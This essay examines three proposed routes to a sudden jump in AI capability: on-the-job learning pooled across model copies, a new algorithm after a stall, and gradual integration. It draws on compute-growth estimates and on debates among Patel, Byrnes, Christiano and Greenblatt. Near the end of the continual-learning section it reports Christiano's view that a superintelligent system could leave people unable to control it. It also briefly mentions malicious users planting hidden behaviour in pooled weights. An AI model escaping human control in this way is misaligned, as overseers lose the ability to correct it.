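# Three pathways to a sudden jump in AI capability: lifelong learning, a breakthrough after a stall, and gradual integration

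## What the three pathways claim

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. People who expect it disagree about how it would come about. Some think the decisive step will be a new ability, especially the ability to keep learning after release. Others think progress with present methods will stall and resume only when somebody discovers a different kind of AI. Still others expect no breakthrough. They think companies will keep making models more reliable, giving them more tools and letting them work alone for longer, until the accumulated changes transform the economy.

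Any of these pathways could involve a capability jump, or discontinuity, meaning an advance well above what one would have predicted from past progress. All three start from the same systems, but they differ in where the jump would come from, and therefore in what an observer would see beforehand.

### How developers build and run current models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next fragment of a very large body of text and adjust the weights slightly to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as programming exercises, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer then normally freezes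 the weights and releases the model, so all its users run copies of the same fixed network.

A released model can still adapt within a single piece of work through in-context learning, which means using the information in its context to do a task better, with no change to its weights. The context is the text the model has as input at that moment, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives an example from co-writing essays with a model. The first few paragraphs are bad, the model's suggestions improve once his rewrites are in its context, and the improvement disappears when the session ends.

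Developers partly make up for this with a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes, memory files and the ability to run in steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses a long session into a summary so that the work can continue. Patel found that it would then often reverse an optimisation that had been hard to achieve, because the summary left out the reason for the change. That was in mid-2025, with much weaker models than those of late 2026, but developers still usually combine fixed weights with external notes.

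### Effective compute

Much of the debate turns on a quantity called effective compute: physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, build its growth rate from three factors. Better hardware yields about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, a trend that goes back six decades. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, so that a developer needs roughly a third as much computation each year for the same result. Multiplied together:

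1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. Each factor is uncertain, and the uncertainties compound. They cite one estimate of six for the algorithmic factor, which would double the product.

Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Spending cannot keep growing that fast forever, but Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

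Nobody has settled how much capability the extra compute adds. If each further step in capability takes exponentially more effective compute, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces only linear improvement. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially.

### The three pathways

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, means gaining lasting skills and knowledge from experience after release without losing earlier ones. On this pathway, a model would retain what it learned on the job, as an employee does, while the hardware and perhaps most of the architecture stayed the same. One known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when its weights change as it learns something new. The jump would be sudden because many copies of a model, working across the economy, could pool their lessons, so that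 in effect one AI would be learning every job at once. Patel expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" when this works, but he doesn't expect it to arrive overnight, because competition pushes companies to release early, broken versions first.

The second pathway begins with a stall, a period in which capability hardly rises despite continued spending and effort. The stall ends with a paradigm shift, when somebody finds a different kind of architecture or learning method. Data centres that companies had built for LLMs would form a compute overhang, which the new algorithm could use at once, so its first strong version would run at large scale. The researcher Steven Byrnes holds a radical form of this view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a method closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain, needing so little compute that existing chips could run hundreds of millions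 of human-level systems almost as soon as it worked.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* argues that LLMs will stall at about the level of existing human knowledge because they get nearly all their power from imitating human text. That argument looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI systems have since produced mathematics that no person had. Genewein and colleagues cite one example, a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. LLMs might still hit a ceiling in other kinds of work. Byrnes's own test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention.

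"Paradigm" can also refer to advances of very different sizes. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) discusses how much of a new paradigm AI would need, and lists landmarks ranging from neural networks in the 1950s, through the transformer architecture in 2017, to models that reason at length before answering in 2024. A missing discovery the size of the 2024 advance would be a much smaller obstacle than one the size of deep learning, and would probably leave more of today's technology in place.

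Gradual integration relies on many ordinary changes, in error rates, memory files, access to company software, price, and how many hours an agent can run before somebody has to step in. It doesn't need a new kind of learning or model. This sort of progress has some precedent. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to the accumulation of many incremental changes, and a smaller share to breakthroughs such as the transformer. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher whom Patel quotes, argued in 2025 that even if AI progress totally stalled, white-collar jobs should be automated within five years because data on their tasks are easy enough to collect. Patel estimated that in the same case less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that cannot build up experience make poor employees.

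Any sudden jump on this pathway would come from crossing a reliability threshold. As long as a person has to check every step of an agent's work, the agent saves only part of that person's time. A slightly more reliable agent may need no checking, and the employer can then reorganise the whole job around it. The improvement that crosses the threshold doesn't have to be larger than earlier ones.

### Continuity, speed and position

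People who argue about these pathways often treat three questions as one: whether progress is continuous, how fast it is, and whether a jump would come before or after human-level AI.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. Its example is computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a five-year jump would be a method that needed about 243 (3⁵) times less computation for the same performance. The measure takes some judgment, because it depends on how the past trend is extrapolated. After a long stall, even a modest advance would count as decades of progress if compared with the flat years just before it, but might only bring AI back to trend if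 compared with the decade before the stall.

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, shows this without building in any discontinuity. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of the model, estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of economic tasks, weighted by their economic importance, to AI that could automate all of them. The median guess is that the more capable AI would need about 3,000 times as much effective compute to train, and that effective compute would be growing about twentyfold a year by then, partly because AI would be speeding up AI research. That gives roughly three years. More aggressive assumptions give half a year, and conservative ones sixteen years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*,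 an essay about this work, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

The usual vocabulary hides this. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead, which AI Impacts records. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.)

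A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. It need not arrive later than a fast one, since useful early systems could speed up work on their successors. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean "far off", and recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

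Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, named two hypotheses about where the jump occurs, which people had been discussing as one. Sudden emergence is a jump to human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines it as a series of mostly inconsequential systems followed by an abrupt leap to extremely capable ones. Explosive aftermath is a jump from AGI. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes the hypothesis that once the first highly capable system exists, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence, a level far above human ability. Someone can accept either hypothesis without accepting the other.

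Gradual integration rules out sudden emergence almost by definition, but explosive progress could still follow if capable systems take over improving AI. In Patel's scenario, much of the sudden change comes after the new ability arrives, since a model that learns from every job might become a superintelligence in practice without any further advance in algorithms. Byrnes expects the two jumps to nearly coincide. *Foom & Doom 1* allows between zero and two years from when the new method seems irrelevant to when it yields superintelligence, and does not rule out that a single training run could cover the entire transition.

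### Ability, economic value and effects on the world

Anyone forecasting a jump also has to say what will jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three targets for a forecast: technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. It attributes part of the disagreement among forecasters to confusion between them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report discusses, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. Differences in the wording of a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, much less than the 69-year gap between these two medians.

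Economic value can also jump without a jump in ability. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and that AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1 for simplicity, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
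| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI output follows a single smooth exponential. Someone watching only total output would see almost no growth for two years and explosive growth by the fifth. Total output very nearly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would take it past double, so this abrupt-looking case passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

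Conversely, an ability may appear suddenly in a laboratory but spread slowly, because firms have to buy it, trust it and rearrange their work. Davidson's model leaves out this delay. AI can also affect the world before it produces much economic value. For example, a system that could break into most computer networks would change international security as soon as one government or criminal group had it, regardless of its effect on world output.

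The pathways can also combine. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about their own, different set of routes beyond human-level AI, stressing that they are not mutually exclusive and may run in parallel. For example, LLM agents might improve by small steps until they can do machine learning research largely unaided, and then find the new learning method that human researchers had missed. Progress up to the discovery would be gradual, but the discovery could still bring a jump. Byrnes considers this possibility in *Foom & Doom 1* and doubts it, expecting LLMs to help with the search as earlier software tools did. But he is not sure it matters who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with the world that comes after it.

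## The argument that learning on the job would bring a jump

The essay that Patel published in June 2025 set off much of the current debate about continual learning. Its argument has four premises:

1. Models do not get better with practice, as employees do.
2. This limits their value at work more than any lack of raw ability.
3. Once models can learn on the job, copies doing many different jobs could pool what each has learned.
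4. A model that improved in this way could soon work like a superintelligence, even with no further progress in algorithms.

To support the claim about practice, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, because the skill has to build up in one player. Patel thinks correcting a model through written instructions has the same flaw.

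The claim that this is the main limit on a model's value is easier to dispute. In mid-2025 Patel still paid a person to tidy up transcripts because Claude 4 Opus, which could technically do the work, could not learn his preferences. A follow-up, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), describes a dinner with a biologist who had to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, then another for the next small task, when a person can learn each from a few words of explanation.

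Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under Patel's June essay that models are usually limited by problems other than an inability to learn on the job. He argued that the agents of mid-2025 could not match what a skilled programmer does in three hours, and that they typically failed because they worked poorly on their own or got confused, which more time in the job would not have fixed.

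Models have since become far more able, which allows a rough check. In November 2026, Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but cannot be his video editor. This is roughly what one would expect if raw ability was not the main constraint on that job. However, it is one employer's experience, and a model might fail at video editing for other reasons, such as trouble with video itself.

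### How copies would pool what they learn

Pooling, which is what would make the jump sudden, would run as a repeating cycle.

Each copy of the AI first works at its own job and builds up a record of what happened. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sketches how this might look at the end of 2027. A copy works alongside a person for a week, and then the person gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

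The developer then selects what to keep. Much of a week's transcript will never matter again, and an employee doesn't improve by memorising every conversation. The developer also has to screen out bad work, customers' secrets and attempts by malicious users to plant hidden behaviour in the model.

The developer then merges the lessons into the shared weights, adjusting them until the model, starting with an empty context, behaves much as the experienced copy did with a week's work in its context. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested a version of this to Patel in which specialised agents work and a central model periodically absorbs their lessons in one batch. Patel acknowledges in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that combining lessons from many jobs may be harder than updating a separate set of weights for one customer, but he expects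 developers to solve that too.

Finally, the developer tests the merged model and distributes its weights, so every copy begins its next job with lessons from all the others. Cursor, which makes programming tools, already runs a narrow version of this loop. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 reported from a panel of AI researchers in September 2026 that Cursor evaluates its Composer model on an internal benchmark every five hours, releases the new version if it has improved and otherwise discards it.

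Cursor Tab, another Cursor model, predicts which edits a programmer will accept. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with that one objective, which is far from learning many different jobs. Patel concludes that current methods of adjusting weights need a huge number of similar examples. As of June 2026, he knew of no product that learned different things for different users in this way. One person's sessions don't contain enough data for that.

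Sharing weights is also cheaper. Computers run a model efficiently only when they process many requests with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that the model DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400. A large company could generate enough requests to justify its own version, but serving one person with personal weights might take 100 times as much computation per request.

### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 copies each work 2,000 hours a year, about as much as a full-time employee. Together they work 200 million hours a year, equal to 2,500 forty-year human careers.

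Many of those hours will repeat one another. For simplicity, let a fixed share of each copy's hours be new to the whole pool, and let the rest be identical for every copy, so that it counts only once. The pool then contains this many hours of distinct experience:

2,000 × (1 − share) + 200,000,000 × share

The gain depends on how much a model learns from each extra hour of experience. In December 2025, Patel guessed, without data, that learning from deployment might follow a power law in the number of copies, where each tenfold increase brings the same proportional improvement. The table applies a power law to distinct experience instead, with an exponent of 0.2 chosen only for illustration, so ten times as much experience removes about 37% of mistakes. The baseline is also an assumption: a model with one copy's yearly experience makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 tasks.

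| Share of hours that are new | Distinct hours | Multiple of one copy's year | Mistakes per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 202,000 | 101 | 40 |
| 1% | 2 million | 1,001 | 25 |
| 10% | 20 million | 10,001 | 16 |
| 100% | 200 million | 100,000 | 10 |

Pooling helps a lot even when only one hour in a thousand is new. Raising that to one hour in ten gives about a hundred times as much distinct experience but only cuts mistakes from 40 to 16. Adding copies also brings diminishing gains. If one hour in a hundred is new, the first 1,000 copies cut mistakes from 100 to 62, the second 1,000 cut them to 54, and the remaining 98,000 cut them to 25.

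A fixed share is probably generous, because the more copies are at work, the fewer situations are new to all of them. Patel doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. The reinforcement learning researchers Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed give a reason to think new situations would run out more slowly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they discuss their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations.

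The example also assumes that a model learns as much from an hour of work as a person would. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people take in about 200 million tokens (short fragments of text) by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times the human figure. If the same gap applied at work, the 200 million hours in the example would teach the model only as much as one employee learns in a year. The real gap is probably smaller, since a trained model already knows a lot when it starts a job. Even so, the result depends heavily on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example.

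Diminishing returns would also limit the leading company's advantage. With an exponent of 0.2, a company with twice its rival's distinct experience would have a model that made 13% fewer mistakes. That lead is modest, but it could grow if customers moved their work to the better model. In December 2025 Patel did not expect runaway gains for whoever first made continual learning work, because rivals would soon copy the method. By August 2026 Patel was predicting that the returns to being ahead would accelerate, since the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn from it.

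### What customers would allow

Law firms and drug companies have little reason to let a model pass their methods on to competitors. Patel also expects businesses to worry that the developer could charge more, since replacing a model that had months of experience with a company would be like dismissing an experienced employee. He predicts that developers will respond by subsidising customers who let models train on their sessions, and perhaps by denying their best models to those who refuse.

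Customers' refusal to take part would shrink the pool of experience more than it would reduce the gains. In the example with 1% new experience, if only one copy in ten works for a customer who agrees, the model makes 40 mistakes per 1,000 tasks instead of 25. The loss could be greater in practice, because companies would probably guard their most difficult and valuable work most closely.

Patel's premises are also in some tension. His case for learning on the job relies heavily on knowledge specific to one workplace, such as how a laboratory prepares its slides, and most of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Developers can already teach widely useful skills, such as operating a spreadsheet, before release. Pooling would therefore add most for skills that many workplaces share but that developers cannot teach well in advance.

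Patel thinks there are many such skills. A developer can let a thousand agents attempt the same programming task in identical copies of a software project, but it can't rerun an election or a court case a thousand times. The result may also take months or years to arrive, and it may be hard to tell which decision caused it. If models can get this kind of experience only from real work, pooling it could teach them things that training before release can't, though the experience would be slow to collect.

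### Whether longer contexts and retraining would be enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that models need to learn as people do. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the AI commentator Zvi (2026) paraphrases him as saying in a February 2026 interview that in-context learning is somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, and that the difference from human learners probably doesn't matter. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as saying in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems".

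New employees often need six months before they are worth their cost. If a model could hold six months of work in its context, it might become just as competent without any change to its weights. Patel replies that keeping experience in context takes far more memory than storing it in weights. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens, which he equates to about an hour of video, would need 320 gigabytes. Training stores only about 0.075 bits per token in the same model's weights, roughly 35 million times less. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the fundamental obstacle. But he thinks compressing experience into weights helps a learner form general ideas, which a perfect record of events would not.

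Simpler methods may be enough for some of Patel's own examples. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests that a model could learn a user's preferences through memory features or a small set of extra weights trained for that user. Greenblatt, in the comment under Patel's essay, thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy-to-use feature.

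Greenblatt also disagrees that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from human learning. He guesses that people at work mostly notice whether something went well and adjust. A model can do the same, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. He thinks these are differences of degree and are already narrowing. He expects developers to compensate by using more computation and more practice environments, and by teaching a lesson once and deploying it everywhere.

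Frequent retraining could provide pooling too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, said in another comment under Patel's essay that developers in the scenario add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing amount of data from real jobs. The panellists in 张's report expected the interval between new models to fall from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. At that point the difference between retraining and continual learning would hardly matter.

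Of these substitutes, long contexts and notes could make a single copy much more useful to its employer, but they would not by themselves combine the experience of thousands of copies. Retraining would combine it, but the benefits would grow as updates became more frequent, with no obvious jump in ability.

### How suddenly the ability would arrive

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar work on the job as easily as a person. An AI video editor, for example, would after six months know his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He expected broken early versions of this ability well before then.

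In December Patel was more explicit that progress would be gradual. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers have been improving since. He thought companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten. A gain spread over that long would be a discontinuity only if it far exceeded five to ten years of earlier progress. That is possible, given how much he expects from pooling, but it is a weaker claim than saying the ability will arrive suddenly.

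Patel also inferred from companies' spending that they didn't expect models to learn on the job soon. They were paying experts to build practice tasks for web browsers, spreadsheets and other software, and that money would be wasted if models could shortly learn these skills at work. This is weak evidence because, as he concedes, teaching a common skill once before release is cheaper than having every copy learn it again.

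Kokotajlo agreed with most of the June essay but gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research first. Patel rejected that order of events in December because he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century.

By November 2026 Patel had largely come round to it. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, through systems that are unusually good at AI research because many of its results are easy to check. He thinks they could make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be general in the way people are. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that automated researchers could produce a highly sample-efficient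 learning algorithm, so developers would no longer need millions of recorded examples of each job.

In this version, continual learning follows from a jump in AI research, though it could still make the jump larger. Pooling lessons across the economy would come later. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ computing operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use as much computation as more than 300 lifetimes of learning. A method that matched the best human learners with the same amount of computation would produce a vastly superhuman system almost at once. If it needed much more computation for each lesson, the change would be slower.

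In November 2026, Patel discussed learning from real-world experience with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. One part of the conversation is titled "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". According to the published summary, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If he is right, a system could become dangerous before a developer deployed it throughout the economy, so keeping models out of most jobs would not prevent the jump.

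### What would test the premises

All four premises are empirical, though the last also depends on what counts as superintelligence. To test whether models improve with practice, an employer could give a model and a new employee the same job for six months and compare their progress. Giving a fresh copy of the model the same tasks at the end would show how much of the improvement came from experience. Repeating the trial with and without notes would show how much of that improvement a scaffold can supply.

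Reviewers could test whether missing experience is the main constraint by sorting a model's mistakes into those that an able newcomer would also make and those that a less able worker with six months at the company would avoid. If a more capable model without new experience avoids most mistakes of both kinds, Greenblatt's explanation is better than Patel's.

The effect of pooling can be tested most directly. A developer could train versions of one model on sessions from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 customers, then test each version at companies whose data it had never used. If mistakes followed a power law, plotting them against the number of customers on logarithmic scales would produce a straight line, whose slope would give the exponent that the worked example had to assume. A flat line would mean that most of what models learn at one company doesn't help them at others.

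The claim about superintelligence is harder to test in advance because it extrapolates beyond any system that developers have deployed. A partial test would be to freeze the learning algorithm and let a pooled model accumulate experience for a year. If its abilities levelled off, or improved only in jobs similar to those it had already done, superintelligence would still require further algorithmic progress.

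## The argument for a discovery after a stall

If the gains from pooled experience level off, AI will need a better learning algorithm to go further. Byrnes expects it to need an entirely different one. He argues that the human brain already runs such an algorithm, that LLMs lack it, and that a small group of researchers could find it. He thinks getting from that discovery to superintelligence would take very little computation or further research.

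### The cortex as proof that the algorithm exists

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from vision to language. The instructions for building it must be short, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to add to these instructions after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets.

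In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still to be discovered. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do. A simulation of a correct and complete theory should be able to see, talk and run a business, but no simulation of these theories can.

Byrnes thinks LLM developers make up for the missing algorithm with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He expects that developers who wanted an LLM to run a restaurant, for example, would collect files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A person taking over a restaurant needs neither, and Byrnes expects the future algorithm to pick up new jobs as people do, so nobody would have to adapt it to each line of work.

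He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²². He estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* assumes millions.

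The research estimate depends on a comparison with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. An LLM quickly becomes useful by imitating people, but imitation does not take it much further. AlphaZero, which had nobody to imitate, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player, but very little more to become far better than any person. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to develop in the same way, with most of the work finished before anyone outside the field is impressed.

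The brain shows that an efficient, general learner is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard the algorithm is to find or how much hardware it would need. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. A computer may not need a byte for every connection, but Byrnes's estimate relies on his view of which of the brain's computations matter, and he doesn't defend that view in the essay.

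One commenter under the essay thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a predictive model of the world, and that LLMs instead lack an equivalent of the brain regions beneath the cortex. If so, the next advance would probably add parts to an LLM, and much of today's technology would remain in use.

### Byrnes's revisions in 2026

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would plateau. In a February 2026 interview he withdrew the word, pointing out that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He also admitted that LLMs could do more than he would have guessed. He still thinks they cannot keep building new ideas on top of new ideas for years. Over thousands of years, millions of people invented mathematics and the modern economy with no outside help. Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs sealed in a data centre could do anything similar. They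 can hold only so much new knowledge in context, and he expects that if they trained on their own conclusions, they would lock in their mistakes and gradually get worse.

The revised claim is harder to test because a limit of this kind might not show up in benchmark scores or company revenue for a long time. Rising scores therefore don't refute it, and the discovery could come without a visible stall before it. The worry about locked-in mistakes applies least to mathematics, where a computer can check a proof before a model trains on it.

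His other update concerns how long researchers would need to refine a new algorithm. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised the efficiency of LLM training less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. He bases much of this estimate on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which reports small experiments on important innovations. The innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

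Byrnes infers that once researchers adopt a new method, they quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. If so, a new paradigm would not need a decade of refinement. He calls this weak evidence and says he is far from an expert on LLM training.

A commenter on the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objects that Byrnes leaves out too much. Byrnes doesn't count reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as an efficiency gain, although it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. If it does count, LLMs kept improving a great deal through new training methods for years after the transformer was introduced, and a new paradigm might also keep improving for years after its discovery.

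### Why nobody would have found it earlier

The main objection is that if such a valuable method existed, somebody would already have found a worse version and made money from it. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the common-sense version, which is that anyone who can build something impressive this year could probably have built something slightly less impressive last year, and that would already have changed a lot.

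Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, disputed this in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and carried 10% as many transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained little that was new but broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees, by his estimate, have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

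Christiano answered that such gaps survive where few people are trying to close them. Individual programmers had written Go programs until DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He expected AI companies to spend so much that few easy improvements would remain for a newcomer to find. He added that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could have a large effect on those abilities. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that opens its first sales department. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design did produce a huge gain in generality, whatever evolution was selecting for, so such changes must exist.

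Christiano's argument about chimpanzees is convincing. A company that could make its product ten times as useful with a small change would try to do so, whereas evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees more useful. His argument about investment is weaker. Companies have since spent enormous sums on AI, as he expected, but mostly on LLMs. This spending makes an easy tenfold gain from LLMs unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against such a gain from methods that hardly anyone is funding.

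Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His examples of ideas that could have come much earlier are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first two are poor comparisons because suitcases and bats had attracted far less research than AI has. Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison because they became possible only after advances in physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may need a similar advance in understanding.

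Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. No one had proved it when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize, but he thought that did not show the proof would be complicated. Many proofs take a lot of work to discover and look elegant afterwards. He thought a fairly simple learning algorithm could likewise take people a long time to find.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt made the objection more specific. Greenblatt argued that before anyone has the efficient version of a brain-like algorithm, somebody will have an inefficient one that needs perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain. A company could run it in a large data centre, combine it with an LLM and use it. Greenblatt therefore expects a system that automates much of AI research to appear more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming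 card.

Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so if the brain's algorithm has 20 components, a partial copy should already do something. A third replied that engineers need not add the components in the order evolution did. Someone copying a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

Byrnes's best answer is that the partial versions would exist but would attract little money or attention until they could do something LLMs can't, because LLMs are already very good. By then, he thinks, the new method would be nearly finished. He also doubts that combining it with an LLM would help, because a learner that automatically repeats what it hears might understand less. Greenblatt thinks developers would find some way to use human data, as they did with early Go programs, and would get useful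 results sooner.

Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, that perform about as well. One commenter concludes that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. These results make a large gain from another architecture of the same general kind less likely. But the alternatives also learn mainly by predicting text, which could be what limits them, so their results are weak evidence about a system that learns in a different way.

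### What each side has to assume

| Question | For a sudden jump | For a smoother path |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | One compact algorithm behind most of human ability | Several improvements, each useful by itself |
| How good are early versions? | Too weak beside LLMs to attract money | Useful alone or combined with LLMs |
| What does the first strong version cost to run? | Little, or no more than existing data centres can supply | More than anyone can supply at once |
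| Where are companies looking? | Mostly in the wrong place | Widely enough to find partial versions |

Byrnes's argument needs most of the four assumptions in the middle column to be true. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance, all four would hold only about a quarter of the time. But they are not independent, because a compact algorithm would also make it more likely that partial versions are useless and that the finished one takes little compute.

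Progress could still follow the smoother path even if one or two of the assumptions behind it are wrong. For instance, if companies were looking in the wrong place, a new method might still take several years to become strong. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### The compute overhang

A discovery after a stall could bring a large jump even if Byrnes is wrong about how cheap the algorithm would be. Suppose capability stalls for four years, and hardware and spending keep growing at the rates that Genewein and colleagues give. Each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, and companies spend 2.5 times as much:

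1.5⁴ × 2.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 × 39.06 ≈ 198

Companies would then have about 200 times as much computation available as before the stall. If spending stopped growing, only the improvement in hardware would remain, and the rise would be about fivefold. (These figures compare what a year's spending buys. Chips from earlier years would add to the total.)

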